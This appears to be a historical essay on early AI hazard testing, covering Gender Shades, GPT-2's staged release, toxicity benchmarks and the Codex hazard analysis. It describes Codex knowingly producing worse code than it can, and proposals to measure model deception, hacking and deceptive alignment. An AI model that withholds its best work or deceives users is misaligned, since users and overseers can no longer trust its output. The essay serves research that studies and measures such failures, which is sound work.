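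The weakness of models is a good explanation for why researchers gave testing a low priority before 2019, but a poor one for why they still did so afterwards. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later gave some support for waiting. It lists behaviours that earlier models did not show, such as scheming and recognising when they are being tested, and advises researchers to postpone questions for which current models are very poor stand-ins. But this advice is about understanding behaviour that does not exist yet. Predicting when models will become able to do something dangerous requires test results from before they can do it. Suppose an attack on a network takes twenty steps, and testers find that one year's model completes none of them and the next year's completes four. Neither model is a threat, but anyone planning safeguards would want to know both results.

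### Fear of speeding up AI

Some researchers worried that measuring a capability might bring it about sooner, because a good test gives developers a target and an impressive result attracts money. If faster progress leaves less time to solve alignment, a careful researcher might choose not to build the test or might keep the results private.

Few machine learning researchers disputed that tests speed up progress. In a 2022 series of forum posts on how to do useful safety research, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote that most of the field advances through well-defined metrics for well-defined goals. They also urged safety researchers to avoid capability externalities, which are unintended boosts to AI capabilities from their work. They were especially sceptical of plans to spend years advancing capabilities in order to reach a safety result at the end, because machine learning was too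 unpredictable.

Hendrycks and Woodside favored measurement in general, even though these two claims together might seem to rule out building tests of dangerous abilities. They thought the first step in any new problem was to define a good metric, and they wanted to use researchers' desire for higher scores to improve safety. Their warning is a reason to be careful about what a benchmark rewards, since a test of honesty and a test of hacking skill would encourage different kinds of progress, but it is not a general reason to prefer theory. Hendrycks had built several benchmarks himself, so he also had a stake in this conclusion.

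Cotra tried to estimate the size of the effect in 2021. She put total spending on AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, about a hundred times the spending on the kind of work she had in mind. An extra dollar for that work would have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI as a whole by the same proportion as it sped up that work. She thought this unlikely, because investors were already excited. However, someone who thinks faster progress is very dangerous would object to a much smaller effect. Cotra accepted that impressive demonstrations were more likely than written arguments to attract investment, and said this somewhat reduced her enthusiasm, largely out of deference to others.

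Others thought the harm had already happened. In a 2022 forum discussion, one participant said that five years of experimental alignment research had produced a lot of progress in capabilities and approximately none on alignment, except perhaps in work on transparency. He had in mind projects such as OpenAI's work on human feedback, which made models more useful. Testing a finished model, by contrast, doesn't improve it. A test can still show competitors what is possible or teach people how to get more out of a model, but the test's makers can limit this by withholding details.

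ARC took this course when it began testing models for dangerous capabilities. In September 2022 Barnes advertised for staff and acknowledged the risk of helping models plan harmful actions. Her team thought it better to see models try to gain power while they were still too weak to succeed, but said it would sometimes avoid a line of work, or not publish it, to prevent harm. In 2023 Christiano went further and defended sharing information about what language models can do. He accepted that sharing it might attract more investment to AI but thought it would reduce the risk overall.

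ARC's statements came after this period, from people who had decided to run tests anyway. Cotra's essay is evidence that the worry was common by early 2021, because she called it "a very contentious question" on which people's intuitions differed widely. It is harder to tell whether the worry stopped anyone from building a test, since researchers who drop a project because publishing it would be dangerous have little reason to say so.

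### Leaving the tests to others

One argument for putting theory and interpretability first is that the few researchers concerned about catastrophic risk should have worked on problems that nobody else would. On this view, others would do the testing anyway, because mainstream researchers already published benchmarks and companies had commercial reasons to find out what their models could do.

People in the field reasoned this way before 2022. One sign is Riedel and Deibel's rule of leaving out work that others would probably have done anyway. Cotra devoted a section of her essay to the objection that companies would do the work she proposed because they wanted useful products. She herself argued that research on preventing specific kinds of bad behaviour, such as lies or racist slurs, was less neglected than it seemed, because a large academic field worked on it and companies needed reliable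 products.

She argued, in discussing her own proposal, that neglect can be overrated. When almost nobody works on a subject, a newcomer has no mentors, nobody experienced to hire, and no audience for the results, so one more person may contribute more to a small field than to an empty one. She also thought it mattered who did the work. She guessed that without Christiano, no study of human feedback as large or as good as the one on summaries would have appeared for another year or so, although any company could have done it.

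Cotra was discussing ways to make models more useful, so applying her argument to tests requires a further inference. Mainstream machine learning gave little credit for careful benchmarks, and anyone who relied on it to produce the tests alignment researchers needed misjudged its incentives. In 2023, Shevlane and his colleagues still found very few tests for extreme harm.

A related explanation is that no regulator or company was waiting for test results. It is hard to find an alignment researcher who gave this reason at the time, and the nearest evidence is indirect. Steinhardt argued in 2021 that few people want to build harmful AI, but that nobody knew how large the risks were, and that measuring them would make it easier to raise money and put political pressure on careless developers. In 2022 ARC hoped to produce measurements that companies could base promises on, such as a promise not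 to train a larger model until the current one met some standard of alignment. Both were describing an audience that tests might create, which suggests that there wasn't much of one yet, but not that its absence had discouraged researchers from testing.

### Mathematical taste and tractable projects

The last common explanation is that researchers did what they enjoyed and were good at. Alignment began as a subject for philosophical and mathematical argument, and people drawn to such arguments may find it natural to write more of them. Cotra said that progress in theory often took "a particular kind of inspiration" or a taste that was hard to define, so theorists were an unusual group who might not have been as good at running experiments.

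The explanation fits some founders better than others. Bostrom is a philosopher, but Yudkowsky is self-taught and has no degree. Christiano trained as a theoretical computer scientist, then led one of the most important experiments with human feedback before returning to theory. Training probably influenced what people found interesting, but it did not determine what they worked on. The preference was also less widespread than critics implied, since most of the staff counted in 2022 belonged to groups whose work was mainly or partly experimental.

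Hendrycks and Woodside made a sharper criticism in 2022. They said people in new fields tend to treat their problems as mathematics even when the problems don't suit it, and called this "overtheorizing". An example would be studying differential geometry as the first step in building a mail delivery robot. They argued that computer vision researchers had made this mistake on a large scale in the 1980s. Talented people treated vision as applied mathematics and studied subjects such as geometry and control theory, but many of the problems they worked on turned out to be unnecessary for recognising objects. Deep learning, which came to dominate the field in the 2010s, owed more to tinkering and large datasets than to their theories.

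They also argued that measurement lasts longer than methods, because new machine learning techniques periodically replace old ones. Someone who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that would still be useful in 2022, but might have built a dataset that was. ImageNet, from 2009, is an example, though most datasets from that year did not stay useful. New techniques can also make a test useless, as when a benchmark built for agents in a simple game is little help in evaluating a language model.

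Cotra had written that most of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover would be experimental, and that she was sceptical of most theoretical work, apart from that of ARC, which her husband Christiano had founded. In the same 2022 discussion as the complaint that experimental research had mostly advanced capabilities, a defender of theory made the good point that theorists had identified the whole problem and explained why it was hard. Cotra agreed that this had been valuable, but compared the early theorists to the founders of a company, who often own only about 10% of it once it has grown large. She was much less impressed by theorists' attempts to solve the problem than by their descriptions of it. Neither disputed that there was a strong case for putting theory first when researchers didn't agree on what to test for.

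Quick feedback may explain the popularity of interpretability better than that of theory. In a more recent forum discussion, one participant argued that interpretability is popular because researchers can find well-defined projects and quickly see whether they are making progress, which is untrue of most alignment research. He thought many people were studying what was easy to study instead of looking where the answers were. Another participant said that interpretability also teaches skills that lead to well-paid jobs in machine learning. Both were describing a later, larger field, in which companies had whole interpretability teams, so their explanations may not apply to the small group around Olah in 2020. They also don't explain why people chose interpretability over benchmarks, which offer well-defined projects and quick results too.

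The DeepMind team's experience casts some doubt on the claim about feedback. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. It judged its progress by how accurately those parts could reconstruct the original activity. The accuracy improved, but the team could not say what a given level of error meant, or how low it had to be for the technique to be useful. It learned far more from trying the technique on practical tasks, where simpler methods often did as well or better. The team now recommends that interpretability researchers test their understanding on a task with an objective result.

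## Who tested models for hazards before 2022?

People who studied fairness, language processing, public policy or terrorism did much of the hazard testing before 2022. Alignment researchers also contributed, with benchmarks such as ETHICS and TruthfulQA and part of a 2021 paper on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Some of this work appeared in conference papers, and some in company reports and appendices. A test may have ended up in an appendix because colleagues thought little of it, or because the testers weren't writing for conference reviewers.

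### Face analysis in 2018

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Joy Buolamwini worked at the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft Research, so one of the products was from Gebru's own employer.

Existing test sets contained too few darker-skinned people to show how well the services worked on them. In one set, released by an American government agency, only 4.4% of the 500 people were darker-skinned women. A service that misclassified a third of those women would have lost only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many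 women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final decisions about skin type.

| Service | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people in the benchmark but at least 61% of each service's errors. A company that saw only the overall error rates, in the first column of figures, might have thought the product was good enough to sell.

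Some of the African photographs were of lower quality, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and skin types varied. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. They did not establish why the services failed, a gap that *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) pointed out. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes a follow-up study which found that skin type had little effect by itself. This finding could help an engineer fix the problem, but it does not help the women whom the service misclassifies.

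The audit had an unusually large effect for a paper about a test. Buolamwini and Raji examined the services again in 2019 and found that the companies in the first audit had updated their systems and made the gaps much smaller, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). *Saving Face* (2020) extended the audits to other tasks, such as detecting smiles, and to Clarifai, a company whose gender classifier nobody had publicly audited. Clarifai's gaps in gender classification were notably larger than those of Microsoft and Amazon, which earlier audits had covered. This is consistent with the idea that public audits pushed companies to improve, though one unaudited company is weak evidence.

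*Gender Shades* appeared as a full paper at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, in February 2018. Its authors had a conference and a community that wanted such tests three years before NeurIPS opened its datasets track. They could test all three companies' classifiers without permission because each company offered a public demonstration. They could not include Google because it had no publicly available gender classifier at the time.

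### GPT-2 and its outside testers in 2019

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse. It released the rest in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported on the tests carried out during those nine months.

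OpenAI gave four outside groups access to the larger GPT-2 models for research, after long negotiations over the terms. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working for Cornell University, had three sizes of GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article, then asked people whether the most readable results were credible. Readers found stories from the smallest of the three credible about 66% of the time. The rate for the two larger models was around 75%, statistically similar to the rate for real articles.

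Hand-picking the best stories shows what a propagandist with an editor could do. To test what a spammer could do automatically, Kreps and McCain ran a second study in which a script removed outputs with obvious faults. Quality improved less between the two largest models than between the two smaller ones. Readers who noticed inaccuracies often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Kreps and McCain had measured how much harm each increase in model size might add, which was useful to a company deciding whether to release the next version.

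The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing. Its researchers compared the most distinctive words in each version's output and checked whether software could sort the outputs by ideology. They used these indirect measures because they had no good way to score ideology directly. They concluded that GPT-2 learned the nuances of an ideology relatively quickly. The other two groups, at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas, studied bias and the detection of machine-written text.

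OpenAI's staff watched public forums for signs of misuse. They found people discussing it, but little evidence that anyone had the skill or plans to carry it out, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that this monitoring would probably miss governments and sophisticated criminals. They also built a detector that recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time. A simpler detector had been right 83% to 85% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 76% when they trained the text-generating model further on Amazon reviews, as someone trying to evade detection might do.

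OpenAI published the results as a company report rather than a conference paper. The report lists its 15 authors in order of contribution, starting with Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI. Alec Radford, who led the work on GPT-2, is seventh. The main text summarizes the outside studies, and appendices give further results. None of this seems to reflect low regard for the work, since the report was partly for people deciding how to publish powerful models, and OpenAI staff had also discussed GPT-2 with members of Congress. The findings had more influence than most conference papers because they contributed to the decision to release the largest model.

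However, the testers depended on the company they were testing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, partly to avoid the perception that auditors could lose access by sharing unflattering results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Solaiman, acknowledges that the staged release caused debate but says others still recommend the tactic.

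### Extremist and toxic text in 2020

When OpenAI developed GPT-3, two of the CTEC researchers assessed whether extremists could use it to spread their ideas and recruit people. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) judged GPT-3 significantly better than GPT-2 at producing extremist text, including imitations of online conversations and persuasive writing. They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and worried more about unregulated copies of the technology.

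McGuffie and Newhouse worked at a centre for terrorism research and wrote a report with an executive summary. Its obvious readers were people who monitor extremism. A machine learning conference would have been an odd place for it, so its absence from one is weak evidence of how machine learning researchers would have received it.

The prize-winning NeurIPS paper that introduced GPT-3 also included an analysis of possible misuse and tests for bias. The award committee may have admired the model and ignored the work on hazards, but including that work evidently did not prevent the paper from winning.

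Later in 2020, Samuel Gehman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings. A model completes each one, and a program called Perspective estimates how likely people are to find the result rude or disrespectful. The team measured toxicity in several language models and tested ways of reducing it. They also examined two large collections of web text, including the one used to train GPT-2, to find out where the toxicity came from.

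*RealToxicityPrompts* was ordinary language research in most respects. It appeared in *Findings of EMNLP*, a new companion to the main proceedings of a leading NLP conference. *Findings* published papers that reviewers thought sound but that were not accepted to the main programme. American science and defence agencies helped fund the work, and OpenAI gave the team access to GPT-3 through a programme for academics.

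Within 15 months of its release, some of the largest laboratories were using this hazard test, built mainly by academics, on their own models. In December 2021, *GLaM* (2021), a Google paper about a new language model, reported results on the test, using a method adapted from two DeepMind papers published that year. The Google researchers found that their model's toxicity closely followed that of the opening it was given. They wrote that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would probably be a serious problem in a product. As with ImageNet's citations, this use does not by itself show that the laboratories respected the test's makers.

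### The Codex hazard analysis

OpenAI's announcement *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (7 July 2021) introduced Codex, a version of GPT trained further on public computer code. In the paper of the same name, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested it on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems they had written by hand. Codex reads a short description of a function and writes the code, which a computer then runs to check whether it gives the right answers. The largest model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3 solved none.

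The result depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets. If it writes n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, the chance that k answers picked at random include a correct one is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Chen and colleagues used 200 answers per problem. A problem that the model solved in only two of the 200 would count as 1% solved with one attempt and about 75% solved with a hundred. Over the whole benchmark, a hundred attempts raised the score to 70.2%. A programmer who wants one good suggestion cares mostly about the first figure, but someone who can check answers cheaply, such as an attacker trying to break into a system, may care more about the second.

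The paper also contains a hazard analysis, a technique from industries such as aerospace for working out how a system could cause harm. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) later explained the method. An analyst normally starts with a good idea of what the system can do, but nobody had one for a model like Codex, so OpenAI tested its abilities first. Codex did fairly well when it had to keep track of two or three variables and struggled with four or more. It failed at programs whose parts had to run at the same time without interfering with each other. The testers then rated each hazard by severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and by probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable).

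For example, they rated the risk that Codex would help hostile groups build weapons systems as 1E. The outcome could be catastrophic, but Codex could not design anything so complex, so they considered the risk acceptable if managers reviewed it. They rated the risk that Codex would respond to buggy code with more buggy code as 2B, which meant "Unacceptable; stop operations and rectify immediately". Safeguards such as automatic security checks lowered the rating to 2C, which required senior managers to decide whether to accept the risk.

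These ratings come from a simplified sample, but the second seems to conflict with what Chen and colleagues said in the 2021 paper, that such behaviour was unlikely to cause significant harm in current models. The difference may arise because Khlaaf and colleagues also counted harm to people who later used the faulty software. Probability ratings also depended partly on judgement, since the testers often had no data to calculate them.

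Some of the tests were what would now be called dangerous capability evaluations. OpenAI's testers checked whether Codex could write malware, find security holes or help with phishing (tricking people into giving away information such as passwords). Codex could not write good standalone malware, though it could write pieces of code that might be useful in a larger attack. It was never better than existing tools at finding security holes, and no better than ordinary language models at phishing. Chen and colleagues concluded that it did not materially lower the barrier to developing malware.

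They reported most of these results as conclusions, without scores, so the tests mostly fall short of Steinhardt's standard of a reproducible quantity. A test of encryption code came closer. The team collected about 30,000 pieces of code that set up encryption and used a program to check them for settings that experts consider unsafe. Codex models often chose unsafe settings, and larger models were not clearly better.

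### The definition of intent misalignment

Chen and colleagues wanted to separate what Codex could not do from what it could do but did not. If a model writes bad code because it can write nothing better, it is incompetent. They called a model misaligned with its user's intentions if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, and two further conditions hold:

- The model is capable of giving the preferred output.
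- The model is capable of telling situations in which the user wants that output from situations in which the user wants the other one.

A model counts as capable of a task if people can get it to do the task by changing the prompt, or by training it further on much less data than it was originally trained on. It also counts as capable of the task if it can do another task that requires it. For example, a model that can add three-digit numbers can presumably add single digits.

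The definition let researchers test for misalignment without settling whether Codex had intentions. Codex had learned to continue text as its training data would, so they could expect it to follow confused code with more confused code, however well it could program. A few months earlier, Cotra had described a similar gap between what GPT-3 could do and the medical advice it gave.

Chen and colleagues acknowledged problems with the definition. A user may want code to be correct, short and readable all at once, so a model that does badly on one of these might still be making a reasonable compromise. The rule about second tasks is also hard to apply from the outside, because a model may have found a way to do the second task without the first. Neither problem matters much for the experiment with Codex, since hardly anyone would accept a wrong answer for the sake of neater code.

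### The experiment with buggy code

The testers wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each of 30 HumanEval problems. The bugs were mistakes programmers typically make, such as counting one step too few or mistyping a single character. The code often ran without an error message but gave the wrong answer.

They then tested Codex models of different sizes on 158 problems from the benchmark. Each problem came after three solved examples with correct code, three with subtle bugs, or none. In some cases they added an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs. No problem appeared among its own examples.

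Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. Even with no examples, Codex did significantly worse than after correct ones, so it could write better code than it usually wrote.

This satisfied the first condition in the definition, but the team did not directly test the second. They assumed that Codex could tell when a user wanted code without bugs, because a little extra training would easily teach it to recognise an instruction asking for correct code. The assumption is reasonable, but the finding of misalignment depends on it.

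Codex may instead have written worse code after buggy examples because they were unlike the code it was trained on. Chen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter much, because public code contains many similar mistakes. They could have tested this further by giving Codex correct examples in an unusual style. If those had also made its code worse, unfamiliarity would have been a better explanation.

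Some growth in the gap, measured in percentage points, was almost inevitable as models improved, though Chen and colleagues took it as a sign that misalignment would probably persist, and might get worse, in larger models. The smallest Codex model solved only 2% of HumanEval problems on its first attempt in the ordinary test, so buggy examples could not have lowered its score by much. The largest solved 28.8%, so its score could fall much further. A larger model could also write better code than a smaller one after both kinds of example and still show a wider gap.

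Hazards don't necessarily grow with model size. In *Code Red!* (2025), researchers asked a range of models for harmful programs and found that larger models generally produced less harmful output, though with exceptions. The Codex experiment instead used harmless requests and measured whether a model performed as well as it could.

### Low status or a different audience

The Codex paper is the best of these cases for comparing the status of different kinds of testing, because it reports both coding scores and hazards. The hazard analysis is the seventh of nine sections, and only the last sentence of the abstract mentions it. The paper gives HumanEval scores as exact numbers but shows the results of the experiment with buggy code only in graphs.

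But one of those graphs is in the main text, alongside a short explanation of misalignment. Four of the eight appendices cover hazards, and the other four give details of the coding tests, including a proof about how to calculate the score. An appendix was therefore a normal place for technical detail, whether the definition of misalignment or the proof. Khlaaf and colleagues published the full hazard framework only in July 2022, a year after the paper. The delay could mean either that the framework was a low priority or that it was too long to include.

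People who worked on alignment also contributed, so the work was not confined to a separate policy team. Jan Leike, William Saunders and Beth Barnes, who all worked on alignment, were among the paper's 58 authors, as was Brundage. According to her METR staff biography, Barnes evaluated code models for misalignment before their release while she was at OpenAI.

The paper's stated aims are the clearest sign that hazard testing was still unusual. Chen and colleagues wanted to "encourage a norm of performing detailed impact analysis" in major machine learning projects, and they hoped that measuring alignment would become standard practice. Soon afterwards, Barnes appealed for more people to do such work.

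A different audience explains the placement of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 reports better than low status does. *Gender Shades* shows that a hazard test could win attention and change products. But these cases are not a fair sample, because tests that reviewers rejected or companies kept private are much harder to find. Tests may also have been scarce simply because outsiders could test the larger GPT-2 models and GPT-3 only if OpenAI gave them access.

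## What did the first proposals to evaluate extreme risks ask for?

The proposals of 2020 and 2021 specified either who should check AI systems or what to test them for, but rarely both. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., April 2020) recommended outside audits and red teams. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) suggested a way to choose early warning signs, and *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) recommended that governments track what AI could do. Later in 2021, Barnes offered money and advice to people who would measure misalignment in existing models, and Steinhardt, writing for Open Philanthropy, called for grant proposals on measuring risks.

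| Proposal | What to measure | Who measures | Who acts on the result | What existed or followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Whether developers' claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy are true | Outside auditors, red teams, members of the public | Developers, users, regulators | A database of AI incidents, already begun |
| Cremer and Whittlestone | Milestones that would unlock many later advances | Panels of experts | Policymakers and citizens | Two worked illustrations |
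| Whittlestone and Clark | Abilities and effects of AI systems, and trends in research | Governments, with contractors | Governments | A list of possible pilot projects |
| Barnes | Gaps between what a model can do and what it does | Any serious researcher | Mainly developers | An offer of funding and advice |
| Steinhardt | Failures that grow with scale, and risky new abilities | Grant recipients | Developers and policymakers | Grants to at least two researchers |

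### Audits and red teams

By 2020 more than 80 organisations had published principles for ethical AI, but outsiders could rarely check whether a company followed its own. Brundage and colleagues contrasted this situation with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, technical standards and institutions rather than on an aircraft manufacturer's publicity. They wanted AI developers to make "verifiable claims", which other people could support or refute with evidence.

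An outside auditor would make this possible without exposing trade secrets. If a company claimed to have tested a system thoroughly before release, the auditor could examine the company's private records and report whether the claim was true. The auditor might be a public body with power to punish companies or a private firm of experts. Brundage and colleagues left open who would pay. One option was a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcome it wants and private regulators compete to achieve it. But nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI, so Brundage and colleagues recommended only that a task force study the options.

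They went further on red teams, which they thought every organisation developing AI should use. They suggested that red-teamers from different companies form a professional community, so that small developers could benefit from the experience of large ones. They also warned that if red-teamers all learned the same methods, they might miss the same flaws and give everyone a false sense of security.

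Brundage and colleagues also recommended that developers pay members of the public who found bias or safety problems, as software companies already paid for reports of security holes. They wanted developers to share accounts of AI systems that had caused harm or nearly done so. Because reporting a failure embarrasses a company and lets its rivals learn from it, they suggested that a neutral organisation collect the reports and remove the names. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry and civil society, had already begun a database of publicly known incidents.

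These recommendations were much more about access and incentives than about what the tests should contain. The report's examples of systems to audit included self-driving cars, medical AI and search engines. If a company had let an auditor check whether its language model could help with a cyberattack, the auditor would have had to invent the test. Barnes and Jack Clark, two of the report's many authors, both soon wrote more specific proposals.

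### Early warnings and government monitoring

Several projects were already tracking progress in AI, but Cremer and Whittlestone thought these did little to identify the most important advances. They proposed looking for "canaries", named after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event, such as AI that can manipulate an election, then draw an arrow from each milestone to any other that it would make easier to reach. A milestone is a canary if many arrows lead out of it or if it lies on the only path to something important.

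To study election manipulation, researchers might first interview people who run political campaigns online. They might learn that voters stop replying once they realise they are chatting with a bot. Specialists in language technology and in how children learn to speak would then map the advances that could make bots more convincing. Sentiment analysis, or detecting the attitude or emotion in a text, might turn out to be a canary (an early warning sign), and regulators could watch research on it.

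Cremer and Whittlestone also tried the method on AI that matches an average adult at economically useful mental tasks. They picked three candidate canaries from interviews in which 25 experts had described what machine learning still lacked. These were separating a scene into parts that a system can recombine, flexible memory, and reasoning about things the system cannot see, such as intentions. They drew the arrows themselves, although the method was meant to have a varied group of experts argue about them. A government that wanted to watch for flexible memory would still have needed a test for it.

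Cremer and Whittlestone preferred false alarms to missed warnings, so they suggested a low bar for calling something a canary. They hoped that warnings would give citizens time to debate a technology before companies deployed it, though this would fail if the later advances came too quickly. They also admitted that a good map of milestones might speed up AI progress by showing researchers what to work on. They won the best-paper award for the idea at a 2020 workshop on evaluating progress in AI.

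In a paper later in 2021, Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments monitor AI. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as doing so repeatedly. This definition of measurement is looser than Steinhardt's and covers counting research papers as well as testing systems. They modeled their proposal for testing on the work on face analysis. After *Gender Shades* examined a few companies' products in 2018, the American standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems in 2019 and found large differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously, partly because companies keep updating their products.

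They also wanted governments to follow research that had not yet led to products. For example, officials could compare scores on ImageNet with scores on deliberately difficult versions of it. If the ordinary scores rose much faster, companies might soon sell systems that worked well in demonstrations but failed in unusual conditions. A sudden increase in research on AI for cyberattacks could prompt a government to spend more on defence. In robotics, governments might have to create the measures first, because robots break and no two laboratories have the same set-up.

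Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should set the goals and keep the data even if contractors did some of the work. They predicted that companies would otherwise pay for measurement that served narrow commercial interests. Their warning is somewhat more credible because Clark worked at an AI company, Anthropic.

Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to demand access to companies' internal systems. Apart from some confidential sharing of information about security threats, officials would examine only what an ordinary customer could buy. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, had wanted auditors to see private information. The difference matters for extreme risks because a government that can examine only products on sale can discover a dangerous ability only after the public has access to it. Whittlestone and Clark's best remedy was to track who was using large amounts of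 computing power, which could show where a powerful model was likely to appear but not what it would be able to do.

### Barnes's call for measurements of misalignment

Barnes asked for experiments that people could run right away on existing language models. The experiments would look for misalignment as the Codex paper defined it, where a model knowingly gives the user a worse answer than it could. She wrote that she would be excited to fund them, and she and William Saunders, who had also worked on the Codex paper, offered to advise anyone serious about the work. She did not think the work required much experience with machine learning or programming.

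One suggestion was to repeat the Codex experiment with trivia. A tester shows a model several questions with their answers, then asks a new question. In half the trials the answers shown are correct, and in the other half they are common misconceptions. If the model does worse after the misconceptions, it must have been able to answer some questions it got wrong. The tester would still have to rule out that the model was doing what the user seemed to want, since a user who lists five misconceptions might want a sixth. The Codex team had dealt with a similar problem by adding an explicit request for correct code in some trials.

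Another suggestion was to find out whether a model "knows" that its code contains a bug. A language model writes in small pieces of text, and at each point it gives every possible next piece i a probability pᵢ. A standard measure of its uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which is 0 if the model is certain of the next piece and 1 if it is split evenly between two. Barnes proposed using this number, together with the probability the model gave to the code it wrote, to predict which lines have bugs. If the predictions were good, she would conclude that the model often knows when it has made a mistake, even if it doesn't tell the user.

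That conclusion may be too strong. Difficult lines could contain more bugs, and a model could be uncertain about them only because they are difficult, without knowing which lines are wrong. A tester could check this by comparing the model's uncertainty on correct and faulty versions of equally difficult lines. In a discussion of her call, Barnes accepted that such inferences require assumptions about what happens inside a model. She suggested that a model might use some knowledge to plan but be unable to report it, much as people have subconscious knowledge.

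In the same discussion, a reader proposed measuring how well a model could deceive people if it had a reason to. The tester would give it a secret, interrogate it, and count how often it changed the subject or made things up. Barnes agreed this would be useful and pointed to a crude test she had tried. The reader's proposal was closer to dangerous capability evaluation than most of Barnes's own list, because it would measure what a model could do to people rather than whether it did its best for them.

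### Open Philanthropy's call on measuring risks

Open Philanthropy published its call in October 2021. Steinhardt, with input from Barnes, asked for ways to measure failures that might get worse as models improve and new abilities that might appear without warning. He listed "deception, hacking, resource acquisition, or ability to model the training process" among the abilities to track. Hubinger and his colleagues had made the last of these one of their conditions for deceptive alignment in 2019.

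A large funder had a recognisable list of dangerous capabilities before 2022. But the list took up half a sentence, and deception was the only item for which Steinhardt outlined a test. The test would compare hurried crowd workers with more careful supervisors, to measure how much more attentive people must be to catch a stronger model's deception. He gave far more space to how models fail when circumstances change and how they exploit mistakes in how people score them.

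Steinhardt was also interested in how quickly abilities emerge. He noted that in the GPT-3 paper, making a model four times larger raised its score on one translation test from 5 to 25. On a test of physical common sense with two possible answers, a model 1,750 times larger got 85% right instead of 65%. That is about 10 points per doubling in size on the translation test and about 2 on the other. The two scales are not equivalent, but a developer who tested only every fourth doubling could easily be surprised by a model's ability to translate and not by its physical common sense. Steinhardt therefore wanted researchers to look for precursors, which are simpler abilities that appear before a dangerous one.

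### From one example to a forecast

Steinhardt ranked research by how much it would help people predict future systems, in four steps:

1. Find any example of a failure.
2. Study it systematically.
3. Learn whether it becomes more or less common as models, data or other resources grow.
4. Describe the growth in numbers.

The Codex experiment illustrates the steps. A programmer who sees Codex follow one buggy function with another has found an example. Testing Codex on many problems, after both correct and buggy code, is a systematic study. The Codex team reached the third step by repeating the test on models of different sizes and finding that the gap between the two conditions grew with model size. The fourth step would have required an equation that fitted the results and could predict the gap in a larger model.

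Researchers often try an equation of the form

y = aNᵇ

where y is the rate of failure, N is the size of the model, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. Suppose a model with 1 billion adjustable numbers fails 2% of the time and one with 10 billion fails 4% of the time. Then b is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, and the equation predicts a rate of 8% at 100 billion. These figures are invented, and two points are far too few to trust. The equation must also break down eventually, since no rate can exceed 100%. But a forecast like this can turn out to be wrong, which makes it more useful to a developer than a warning that failures may increase.

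The first of five criteria for grants was whether the work looked ahead. Steinhardt would judge a proposal against what people already knew, so any systematic study had value where only anecdotes existed. The other four criteria were whether the measurement was sound, the topic was relevant to the long-term safety of AI, the data were varied enough to support general conclusions, and the methods were good. For the methods, he wanted applicants to estimate how noisy their results would be and to include controls. He also promised to value a good attempt to find deception even if it found none.

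These criteria rewarded much of what machine learning conferences had tended to overlook. Applicants did not need a new algorithm or a record score, and careful checking helped a proposal instead of only delaying it. The call gave people who wanted to measure risks an alternative to the conferences, at least if they could get a grant.

### The grants that followed

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* invited anyone to apply for up to $1 million over two years, with applications due on 10 January 2022. Its four subjects were measurement, interpretability, human feedback, and truthful and honest AI. Steinhardt thought good projects on measurement could use $10 million or more.

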